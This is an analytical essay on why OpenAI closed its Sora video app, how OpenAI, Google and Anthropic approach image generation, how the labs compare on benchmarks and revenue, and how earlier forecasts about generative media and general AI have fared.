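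In November 2026, OpenAI brought back a simple form of animation with Images 2.6, an image model that can make short looping GIFs. The model draws a sheet of successive frames, which then play in order, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI представила модель Images 2.6, яка вміє створювати GIF-анімації* (2026). These loops can't replace Sora's videos, but they support Brockman's point that a new feature is easier to add to a branch the company already maintains.

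Brockman says the choice was about "sequencing and timing" rather than importance. OpenAI is continuing some of the Sora research for robotics, which he expects to be transformative but still considers partly a research problem. The Decoder reports that this work will be smaller in scale and won't include consumer products. So the closure is evidence that OpenAI gave up on the app, but not that it stopped believing video could teach a model about the world.

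Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text, and noted that Hassabis had said Google's Nano Banana image model felt particularly close to AGI. Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and said that a company has to make a bet. That is a fair answer, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the question about text models has been settled. He also didn't mention that if video turns out to matter for robots in a few years, OpenAI will have to catch up with companies that kept working on it, and without Peebles, who has left.

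### Other explanations

Competition in coding probably explains the timing better than anything about AGI. According to ARY News, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was taking customers from OpenAI while a whole OpenAI team worked on Sora. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, warned staff in a memo about "distracting side quests". Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind in making its coding models work on the messy software that companies use, though he thought it had since caught up. This adds to Brockman's explanation, because demand for coding tools helped make chips scarce.

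OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) links the closure to these plans. Investors would presumably rather hear about business software than a free video app with a shrinking audience. This motive is plausible, but no one at OpenAI has confirmed it, and the savings would hardly have shown up in the company's accounts.

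Sora 2 drew many complaints about copyright and deepfakes. At first it could imitate copyrighted characters unless their owners objected, and the head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, criticised OpenAI for this within a week of the launch. A Japanese industry group asked the company to stop using its members' work. Families of dead celebrities complained about fake videos of their relatives, and OpenAI blocked users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

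These disputes must have made Sora less attractive to keep, but they probably weren't decisive. According to Futurism, the Journal's investigation didn't find that legal liability was behind the closure. OpenAI gave up the Disney agreement, which would have removed one large source of conflict, and kept its image generator, which can also imitate characters and real people.

The fall in users is harder to interpret. In the Sequoia Capital interview, the team said that almost everyone who got into the app made a video on the first day, and that people made something on about 70 percent of return visits. These numbers don't measure how many people came back. The rate of creation can stay high while most users leave, because the enthusiasts are the ones who stay. Fewer users should also have made fewer clips, which would have lowered the cost of running Sora but removed most of the reason to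 run it.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI closed Sora because of worries about addiction. According to Constantin's headline, OpenAI closed it for the same reason Altman deleted TikTok. Altman had made himself use TikTok to learn about social video, and deleted it after a three-hour session one Saturday. But Constantin's article gives computing as the reason for the closure, and the Sora team had designed its feed to get people making videos instead of scrolling.

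### Licensing Sora to its former head

Peebles has now founded a start-up with Jeffrey Katzenberg, the Hollywood producer who co-founded DreamWorks Animation, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The company makes AI video tools for film-makers. It first intended to train its own models, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*.

On 12 October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was considering a different arrangement, in which the start-up would sell software and services built on Sora. PYMNTS notes that the report relies on a single source. It was not clear whether OpenAI would hand over Sora's weights (its learned parameters), but the start-up would get enough access to customise the model substantially.

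If the start-up had the weights, it could run Sora on computers it rented itself, and OpenAI could earn something from a finished model without taking computing away from GPT. If OpenAI ran the model for the start-up, Sora would again take computing away from GPT, which was part of the problem OpenAI closed it to solve, although this time a customer would be paying for the clips.

A licence would also suit film-makers better than the app did. A studio that saves a day of filming can pay far more than 14 cents for a clip. Failed attempts also matter much less in film-making than in simulating the physical world, because a studio can reject nine out of ten. But commercial success would show only that film-makers will pay for Sora's videos, not whether more video training would make OpenAI's models better at physics, robotics or anything else.

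## Image generation as a product: the choices of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI closed Sora but kept the image generator in ChatGPT, which has far more users than Sora ever had. Google offers tools that generate images, video and interactive worlds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no image or video generator. If generation brings a lab users and money, comparing the three companies should give some sign of it.

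### A million sign-ups in an hour

OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, and people used it to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. Altman said that a million people signed up for ChatGPT in a single hour the following Monday, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* (2025). In 2022, ChatGPT took five days to reach its first million users. More than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the image generator's first week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025).

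Image generation attracted more users than OpenAI's chips could handle. Altman wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and announced temporary limits, with three images a day for free accounts, according to TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’* (2025). He also warned that the chip shortage could delay OpenAI's other products, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* reports.

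Sign-ups are only part of what a company would need to know before deciding that this was a good trade. The monthly value of an image generator to the rest of the company is roughly

$$V=N\,s\,m-K$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who come for the images, $s$ is the share who stay and wouldn't have come otherwise, $m$ is the monthly income from each of them after the cost of serving them, and $K$ is what the chips could have earned elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people arrive and 2 percent become subscribers worth $10 a month each. That is $200,000 a month, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If 20 percent subscribe, it is $2 million. OpenAI's announcements give a good idea of $N$ but no figures for $s$, $m$ or $K$, so they don't show that the new users stayed or paid.

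People kept making images after the first week. By September 2026, users were making more than 3 billion a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). That is over four times the first-week rate, though the newer figure also includes images made through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build its models into other software. Image generation has stayed popular for 18 months, too long for a fad, while interest in the Sora app faded in less than six. But many of these images may come from people who already paid for ChatGPT for other uses, such as writing emails, and OpenAI would have had those subscriptions anyway.

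OpenAI has also tried to make images useful at work. Images 2.0, released in April 2026, was better at charts and scientific diagrams and was part of an effort to appeal to professionals, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026). It was also available in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Images 2.5 followed in September and cut waiting time by up to half. OpenAI sells two versions of it through the API, one for most uses and a slower one for detailed creative work. Developers pay for these images directly, so this income doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT's new users stay.

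### Google, xAI and Meta

Google had a similar surge after it released the first Nano Banana model in its Gemini app in late August 2025. Josh Woodward, who runs the app, said it gained 23 million first-time users in about two weeks and people had made or edited 500 million images. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that Gemini had 450 million monthly users in July 2025 and 650 million in October.

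Nano Banana can't be credited with the whole increase. Woodward's 23 million users would account for only about 12 percent of it, even if all of them were still using the app in October. More people probably came for images after those two weeks, but Google was also giving students a free year of its paid plan at the time. A monthly count is better evidence than sign-ups because it includes only people who used the app that month, but it doesn't show whether they paid.

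Google also has more ways than OpenAI to earn money from a generator without selling subscriptions. It has put its Veo video model into YouTube's tools for making short videos, offers advertisers generated pictures for their campaigns, and sells access to its image and video models through its cloud business. If an advertiser can make ten versions of an advert instead of one, Google may sell more advertising even if it gives the pictures away. YouTube's videos have also helped Google train Veo.

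Google's other reason is research. In May 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind wanted to extend Gemini into a world model that could plan by simulating aspects of the world, which he presented as a step towards a universal assistant. Google already uses its generators for some simulation. Its robotics team tests controllers in a version of Veo, and Waymo has adapted Genie 3. Work on Veo can therefore benefit Google through either advertising or robotics even if the other use comes to little, whereas OpenAI did not have a similar range of uses for Sora.

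The motives of xAI and Meta have more to do with social media. When xAI released its Grok Imagine generator in August 2025, Elon Musk likened it to Vine, a defunct app for six-second videos. Meta opened Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, the following month. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI-made posts would become a third major source of material for Meta's feeds, after posts from friends and professional creators. Meta earns money by showing advertisements beside such posts, so it can profit from generated videos even if they don't improve its models. It also worked with the image companies Midjourney and Black Forest Labs on Vibes, so it didn't need to make every video itself.

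### Does an agent need to draw?

All of these are reasons to sell images. Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, has argued that images also deserve scarce chips at a company whose main aim is AGI. Its article *ImageGen is on the Path to AGI* appeared in April 2026, a month after OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The article argues, for two reasons, that models such as Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 are necessary even for a company that is avoiding "side quests", the phrase from Fidji Simo's memo, and still has to meet its revenue and efficiency targets.

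One reason is that images can "close" the loop. Codex can call GPT-Image-2 to make the pictures a product needs while it writes the product's code. Latent Space doesn't describe the steps, but an agent building a bakery's website could draw the page, write code to match the drawing, open the page in a browser and compare a screenshot with the drawing. If the menu covered the photograph of the bread, the agent would change the code and check again.

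Most of this loop doesn't need an image generator. The agent needs to write code, run it and use visual understanding to interpret a screenshot. Karo Zieminski, who builds AI products, tried a version of the loop with Claude Fable 5.2 when Anthropic released it in November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers* (Zieminski, 2026) describes seven tests, which included a poster, a logo, a set of icons and a chart. Claude wrote the designs as code and couldn't see them as it worked, so it made layout mistakes. Zieminski found that showing it one screenshot fixed most of them. Claude couldn't watch an animation, though, and had to review it as a strip of still frames.

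An image generator is useful for the parts of the loop that are hard to describe in code. It can supply the photograph of the bread, and its drawing of the whole page may suggest a design that the agent wouldn't have reached by writing code. But a drawing can also mislead the agent, which might spend an hour trying to reproduce a menu that couldn't work on a phone. Similarly, the models in the chart tests gave wrong answers after redrawing the chart incorrectly.

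Even when the agent needs a picture, it can use a generator trained by another company. Codex calls GPT-Image-2 as a tool, and OpenAI also sells its image models through the API, so a developer could give a similar tool to an agent built on Claude. That agent could then request a picture of a loaf and put it on the page.

Owning the image generator has advantages. A company that rents one from a competitor has to accept the competitor's prices and limits, and may lose access. A company that makes both models can train the coding agent to write better requests for pictures, and can train the generator on the mistakes the agent finds. At 3 billion images a week, even a small saving per image would be worthwhile. These are good commercial reasons to own a generator, but they don't show that AGI requires one. That requirement would be easier to argue for if learning to draw also made the coding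 model better at other things, but Meta's pretraining experiments found little sign of this.

Latent Space's other reason is generality. It says a model can do only so much with text and code, and asks what good AI would be if it took only programming jobs. Whether generality requires image generation is partly a matter of definition, as with the points that Hendrycks and colleagues give for generation. But a company that is short of chips also has to decide what to do first. An AI that could do all programming jobs could presumably do much of the work of building an image generator, but it is much less obvious that an excellent image generator would help to automate programming.

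Latent Space once argued that composing an image correctly was partly "AGI-hard", meaning that it would take something close to general intelligence. Four years later, in June 2026, the newsletter's *Reve 2 and Ideogram 4* (2026) said that this barrier had fallen. The makers of both image models emphasized the use of code to plan a picture's layout. Image generators have been adopting code while coding models have been learning to draw with it, so over time it may matter less to users whether a company has an image model.

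### What Claude can draw

Claude doesn't generate photographs or illustrations the way an image generator does, according to Anthropic's help page *Can Claude produce images?*. In mid-November 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Anthropic still had no text-to-image model (*不调用图像模型，Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 用 Python 代码模拟真实画笔作画*). Amazon's data sheet for Claude Fable 5.2 lists text and images as input but only text as output, according to Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

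A model can also make pictures by writing code that draws them. Since March 2026, Claude has been able to show charts, diagrams and interactive graphics beside a conversation, which Neowin's *Claude just got one step closer to image generation* called the closest Anthropic had come to generating images. The graphics use HTML, the language of web pages, and SVG, a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. If a bar in a chart is too short, Claude can fix it by changing one number, without altering the rest of the chart.

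Anthropic has since built several products on this ability. Claude Design turns a description into a first version of a visual that the user can refine, according to Anthropic's *Claude Design*. In October 2026, the company added Design to every plan, including the free one, and released a test version of Claude Motion, which animates explanations, according to Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026). Dastin and Jayaprakash report in *Anthropic launches dashboard, animation tools for Claude* that users can edit the animations and export them as video files. Anthropic therefore sells software that makes video, though its animated diagrams have little in common with Sora's clips of people.

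Jake Eaton, an Anthropic employee, tested how realistically Claude can draw with code by asking Fable 5.2 to get as close to a photograph as it could. IT之家 describes the result, a picture of a shopping trolley in a car park. Claude wrote a program that simulated brushes and paint and made about 700,000 strokes. Eaton says that such programs are usually 1,000 to 2,000 lines long, and that Claude used no image model and traced nothing.

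Another employee, Michael Graczyk, had Claude paint a bird at sunrise in 111 strokes, none of which it could undo. Claude looked at the canvas as it worked. When the bird's back came out too thin, Claude painted over it with a thicker brush, which left bristle marks that looked like feathers. This is the kind of closed loop Latent Space had in mind, and it doesn't use an image generator.

Employees chose these examples, so they don't show what an ordinary user would get. Zieminski concluded from her own tests that Claude was good at anything that can be described with a grid, but offered no photographs, textures or brushwork. The results differ mainly because Eaton and Graczyk asked for a simulated paintbrush, while Zieminski asked for ordinary design work. Someone who needed a picture of a shopping trolley for a leaflet would rather use an image generator, which could make one directly,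 than wait for 700,000 strokes.

Models can produce simpler drawings quickly. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asks each new one to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG. *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, at its lowest effort setting, took 24 seconds and cost 10 cents. In 2025 Willison found that models that drew better pelicans also tended to be better at other things, but by July 2026 he was losing faith in this because the connection seemed weaker. His test is informal, but it is a reason not to treat drawing skill as a measure of general capability, even when the model draws by writing code.

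### What Anthropic's executives have said

Scott White, the product lead for Claude, gave the most direct explanation for its lack of image and video generation in an interview for the Tom's Guide article *'AI is giving people professional superpowers'*. He said Anthropic had prioritized whatever helps people think and solve bigger problems, and that this had been "the most critical path for us". In his view, the way to safe AGI is to solve really hard problems, often at work. He didn't say that image generation was useless or that Anthropic would never add it.

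Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, had described similar priorities in March 2025, two weeks before OpenAI's image generator became popular. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CPO*, he said the company wanted to help people get work done and was less interested in a chatty service for a billion users. He was talking about consumer entertainment in general and didn't mention images.

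Krieger thought Claude needed better visual understanding. "I think our models don't see as well," he said, and he expected better vision to make new uses possible. Anthropic wanted a model that could read a chart or a screenshot better, which is what an office worker or a coding agent needs most often.

Nothing White or Krieger said suggests that Anthropic rejected image generation for the scientific reasons LeCun gives, or that it had tested whether learning to generate images improves reasoning. Their reasons also fit a company that had fewer chips and staff than Google and wanted to use them for work that businesses would pay for, although neither put it that way.

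### Scores without an image generator

If a lab needed an image generator to build a leading model, Claude should have fallen behind by now. It hasn't. These are results for Claude and its rivals on four tests:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | Fable 5.2: 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.8% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 41.1% |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | Fable 5.1: 52.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 22.4% | – |
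| Unusual machine-learning problems (WeirdML) | Opus 4.7: 76.4% | GPT-5.5: 67.1% | – |
| Control of a simulated two-armed robot (RoboDojo Sim) | Fable 5.2: 64.9% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.8% | – |

The coding scores come from The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, the science scores from Willison, the WeirdML scores from Latent Space and the robot scores from IT之家. Anthropic published all of them except the WeirdML scores, and a company prefers to publish tests on which it does well. The Geek also warns that the coding results depend on the settings. Some of the rival models are not the latest. GPT-5.6 Sol was about to be replaced when Anthropic made the science comparison, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger successor to GPT-6 Astra.

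The WeirdML scores are more independent because an outside tester ran both models, but they date from April and were obtained without extended reasoning. Together, the results are good evidence that Claude is among the leading models, but much weaker evidence that it is ahead.

The robot test is the most interesting of the four, because one would most expect generating images to help a model with physical tasks. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. Results with real robot arms were more mixed. Aris Zhu, an AI researcher, had both models try to paint Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* with a robot arm, and GPT-6 Astra painted faster. It was also the only model that had managed to stand a domino on end, which it did by slowly loosening the gripper so that the domino swung upright under its own weight. We can't tell whether training on images had anything to do with that.

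Controlling a robot also takes planning and precise movement, so neither result is a clean measure of visual understanding. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 analyses images better than its predecessor, but that comparison doesn't show whether Claude now sees as well as its rivals. In April 2026, according to Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was fifth for vision on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. By June, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 was far ahead of other image generators there. Having the best image generator evidently didn't give OpenAI the model that users thought was best at understanding images. However, Arena had yet to test GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, and the two models may share little training.

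### Revenue without an image generator

Anthropic has also brought in a lot of revenue without selling image generation. *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (Mint, 2026), which draws on the company's filing for its planned IPO, reports revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter and about $11.6 billion in the second, which leaves about $17 billion for the third.

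OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports, nearly three times Anthropic's. Alphabet's was over $400 billion, mostly from advertising. We can't learn much about image generation from these totals, because neither OpenAI nor Alphabet separately reports what it earns from images. Images could account for a tenth of OpenAI's revenue or almost none. But Anthropic's growth shows that a lab can build a very large business on text and code.

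Anthropic isn't yet profitable. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, though about $94.3 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because investments that can turn into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. Its operations came much closer to breaking even. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), its operating margin in the latest quarter was minus 3 percent, or a loss of about half a billion dollars on $17 billion of revenue.

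### Did leaving out images help Anthropic?

Leaving out image generation may have helped Anthropic succeed, since it could use the chips and researchers that a generator would have needed for Claude instead. But Anthropic differs from OpenAI and Google in many other ways, and any of them could explain more of its success.

The most obvious explanation for Anthropic's success without image generation is its customers. More than half of the Fortune 500 each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Cyprus Mail. A bank that wants to rewrite old software has little use for image generation, so Anthropic lost few of these customers by not offering it. A company that relied on free users and $20 subscriptions might have lost many more. Anthropic also had a popular coding agent when businesses badly wanted one, and the agent might have sold just as well if Claude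 could generate images.

Anthropic can also raise money from outside investors to pay for computing. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. To help pay for this, it plans to raise money from the public and another $26 billion from business partners that include Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, according to Observer. Investors can thus provide money that another lab might earn from image generation. Google, as an investor, gains from Anthropic's success while keeping its own image generator, Nano Banana.

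The success of OpenAI and Google is hard to reconcile with the view that image generation holds a lab back. Both companies generate billions of images, and their models GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon did well on the Artificial Analysis index. Either company might have done better still without image generation, but we can't observe how OpenAI, for example, would have done if it had turned away the 130 million people who came to make pictures in March 2025.

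Anthropic doesn't sell an image generator, but it could have trained Claude to predict images, and it hasn't published enough about Claude's training to rule this out. Its choice of products is therefore firm evidence that a lab doesn't need to sell an image generator, but somewhat weaker evidence that its models don't need to learn from generating images.

The best choice for Anthropic could also change. Its customers now make slides, dashboards and animations with Claude, and some will want photographs to go with them. Anthropic could train its own image generator, rent one, or leave customers to find pictures elsewhere. When it had little computing power and one very successful product, it lost little by leaving images out. With tens of billions of dollars to spend on computing each year, it could afford a generator much more easily. Whether it should build one would depend on how many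 customers would pay for the pictures and how much the same chips could improve Claude's coding.

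## How earlier forecasts about generative media have held up

A company deciding whether to build an image generator relies on forecasts of how good generated pictures and video will become and how much generation will contribute to general AI. People have published both kinds of forecast for at least ten years, and someone can easily be right about the first and wrong about the second.

### Five pictures by June 2025

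The best-documented forecast about quality is a bet that Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made with a commenter called Vitor in June 2022. OpenAI had recently released DALL-E 2, which drew attractive pictures but muddled the details of a prompt. If asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, it would draw most of the shapes and colours but often combine them wrongly. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the right relation to one another.

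Alexander guessed that "a slightly better language model" would fix most of these mistakes. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that DALL-E lacked "an actual internal world model", and called the problem AI-complete, meaning that solving it would take general AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 Alexander would choose the best image model available and give it five prompts:

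- a stained-glass library scene in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The model would get ten attempts at each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the prompts, at least one attempt was correct in every detail. Gwern, a writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

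Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the bet much easier to win than it sounds. If the prompts were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that drew the scene correctly in only 7 percent of attempts would have about a half chance of passing each prompt, and so an even chance of winning the bet.

### Who had won?

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander reported that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts and another Google model had passed two, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had passed none. Because Imagen wouldn't generate images of people, he had asked for robots instead.

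Many readers thought Alexander was being too generous, and he later agreed to wait. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, showed Imagen's pictures to ten of its raters, and only the cat picture clearly passed. The raters split evenly over whether the llama in the best picture had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, so that they wouldn't just see what they expected to see. None of the guesses it published mentioned lipstick on the fox or a cathedral around the farmer.

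Forecasters still expected Scott Alexander to win his bet soon. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90 percent that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, by the end of 2023, but none did. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen (2024) passed DALL-E 3 on two of the five prompts and Midjourney on none. DALL-E 3 got the cat prompt right in nine of ten attempts and the farmer prompt in two, but failed every attempt at the other three.

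By late 2024 Alexander was close to winning the bet. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, credited Google's newer model with four of the five prompts, though Alexander counted three. On 1 June 2025 the ChatGPT image generator that had become so popular that March passed all five on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

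Alexander's three-year forecast was therefore right, while his claim after three months and the forecasts for 2023 were too optimistic.

### What the bet said about AI in general

Beyond the pictures of ravens and llamas, both men were interested in general AI. If drawing the right scene required a kind of understanding that larger models of the same type could never gain, those models were unlikely to lead to it. Alexander thinks understanding is only the recognition of deeper and deeper patterns, so he expected ordinary progress to be enough.

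Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of this view, accepts that Alexander won but doesn't think the result proves much. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he points out that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. He asked the same ChatGPT model to draw five characters, including a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander also found a longer prompt that the model couldn't manage, though he compares this to a person losing track of instructions after hearing them once.

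Marcus is right that five prompts can't show that a model has mastered compositionality. But the bet counts against Vitor's position, because a model far short of general AI drew scenes that were supposed to need a new kind of system. The models have kept improving since. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. A horse riding an astronaut was one of Marcus's examples from 2022. The astronaut had strange gripping toes, though, and one picture that somebody chose to share doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Marcus predicts that failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, which can't be checked yet.

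The bet is weaker evidence about whether image generation helps to produce general AI. Alexander expected better language models to improve the pictures, and the winning generator was built on the GPT architecture. This fits Meta's finding that training on text improves image generation, while training on image generation does little for language. The better pictures reflected progress in the underlying model but may not have contributed to it.

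### Films and games

Forecasts about films are harder to judge because people rarely say how good the film has to be. According to Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described high-school students making feature-length AI films in coming years. That forecast has no deadline or standard of quality.

Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* is more precise. In this prediction market, people bet play money on whether an AI will be able to generate something like a two-hour crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars, roughly comparable to a big studio film. Traders put the chance at 40 percent in February 2025 and 26 percent in April 2026, the latest figure available. Video generators improved in between, so traders presumably decided that the technology wasn't improving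 fast enough to meet the deadline.

An attempt from July 2026 shows that AI was still far from making a good feature film on its own. In *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, Claude Fable 5 directed eleven other models in adapting William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. The film runs for an hour and 48 minutes and uses 849 clips, selected from more than 6,300. Generating all that footage would have cost about $5,100 at the price of Google's Gemini Omni Flash, which is very little for a film. But the film's maker calls it a failure. Characters' faces changed, dialogue went to the wrong person, and a shot that failed once was more likely to fail again.

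Claude could run the project for hours without help, but it was much worse at judging time. Its first storyboard for a feature film came to only 49 minutes. The project's creator expects all these problems to be fixed by the end of 2027. A commenter on the post is slightly more cautious, expecting films that aren't obviously silly to take two years because the leading labs no longer compete to have the best video generator. If the commenter is right about the labs, OpenAI's decision to close Sora affected how soon such forecasts could come true, as well as how much video people made in 2026.

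Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) includes forecasts the blog's author made in January about video and other AI skills. The author gave an 80 percent chance that by the end of the year AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a coherent four-minute video with at least two characters, and a 20 percent chance that it could make a festival-quality short film of over ten minutes. By 13 August the author had found no clear example of either, but thought the first was on track and wouldn't have been very surprised by the second.

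For games, the equivalent forecasts were an 80 percent chance of a simple illustrated story game with two hours of play, and a 20 percent chance of an excellent text or story game, with at least ten hours of play if text only. The author thought the first had probably come true and the second clearly hadn't. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and others had resolved more than a dozen open questions.

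The author used Claude and GPT models to help with the scoring, and "ahead" means only ahead of one person's expectations. But the results are a reason not to judge general progress by video, because an AI system that could resolve open questions in mathematics still couldn't reliably produce four coherent minutes of film.

### OpenAI's 2016 forecast

In its 2016 post *Generative models*, OpenAI forecast that larger models and datasets would eventually produce "entirely plausible images or videos". It said the deeper promise was that training these models would "endow the computer with an understanding of the world".

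The first forecast was bolder than it now seems. OpenAI's best samples at the time were 128 pixels wide. When it asked people to tell its generated pictures from real ones in a set of very small images, they were wrong only 21 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The forecast has come true, since today's generators produce many images and short clips that people accept as real, but OpenAI did not say when it expected this to happen.

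OpenAI based the second forecast on compression. A collection of 1.2 million pictures took up about 200 gigabytes, while a typical model took up about 100 megabytes, or 2,000 times less. The model couldn't store the pictures, so it would have to learn regularities in them. It might first learn that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and eventually learn about objects and how they move.

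This forecast is right only if a model can use what it learned from generation for other tasks, such as answering questions or planning. Models trained to generate text can clearly do this, as their coding and mathematics show.

The case for images is much weaker. Gains from learning to generate them have mostly been small, expensive to achieve, or limited to visual tasks. OpenAI made a similar claim about video when it introduced Sora in 2024, and researchers still disagree about that claim.

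Whether the post was right therefore depends on what "generative models" means. OpenAI listed sentences and sounds along with images as possible training data, so it can fairly claim that language models proved it right. But nearly all of its examples were pictures, and a reader in 2016 who relied on them would have wrongly expected understanding to come from images first. Many later arguments have the same ambiguity. The success of ChatGPT is evidence that generating text teaches a model a great deal, but people sometimes cite it as though it showed the same about video.

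### Kokotajlo's scenario without generated pictures

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a year-by-year story of AI progress, written in August 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the *AI 2027* scenario. In the story, the big companies build huge models in 2022 "trained on images, video, maybe audio too". These models become chatbots, then learn to work through problems in written notes, and by 2026 are useful assistants. They learn from pictures and video, but no AI in the story produces either.

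The main predictions in Kokotajlo's story have held up well. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) judged 19 of the story's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 completely correct. Written reasoning and assistants that use other software became central to AI progress. But Kokotajlo expected models to take in pictures and video sooner than they did. The first version of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, took in only text.

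Kokotajlo's forecast left out generated media, which was a clear miss about products, since people now make billions of images each week. The omission looks much better as a forecast of what would lead to general AI, because Anthropic built some of the leading models without selling an image generator. But Kokotajlo deserves only limited credit for this, because he didn't argue that generation was unimportant.

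Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that the assistants of 2026 would play video games with their users while chatting about them, and that games would be an important part of how agents learned. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he explains that he hadn't considered the cost. Most games are visual and many run in real time, so a model has to process an enormous number of image tokens, and the feature would bring in little extra revenue. Companies trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

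Kokotajlo's forecast about visual understanding failed mostly for commercial reasons. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours in June 2026, so a general model could play at least a slow game. Forecasts about image and video generation can also fail for commercial reasons.

### LeCun before and after Sora

At the World Governments Summit in February 2024, LeCun expressed doubts about generating video. OpenAI previewed Sora a few days later, and many people took this as one of the fastest refutations of an AI forecast. He was wrong if he meant that nobody could soon generate good video.

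He clarified that he had been talking about something else. According to Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry*, he wrote that there was nothing wrong with Sora's approach for making videos, but that it was "a losing proposition" for understanding how the world works. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes him as saying that modeling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure".

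LeCun's clarification deserves some suspicion because it followed an embarrassing event, but it matches what he had argued since at least 2022. He also kept his position after Sora. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture that March, states that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities". That was already false as a statement about making pictures, so it makes sense only as a claim about what a model learns.

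On that reading, the evidence is mixed. LeCun's own method has had some success. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learned from video to detect when an object vanished or changed shape impossibly, according to The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right about AI again*. As little as 128 hours of video was enough. Large language models that also accept visual input, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than chance. But those models are now old and answer in text, so beating them doesn't show that V-JEPA learns more than a video generator.

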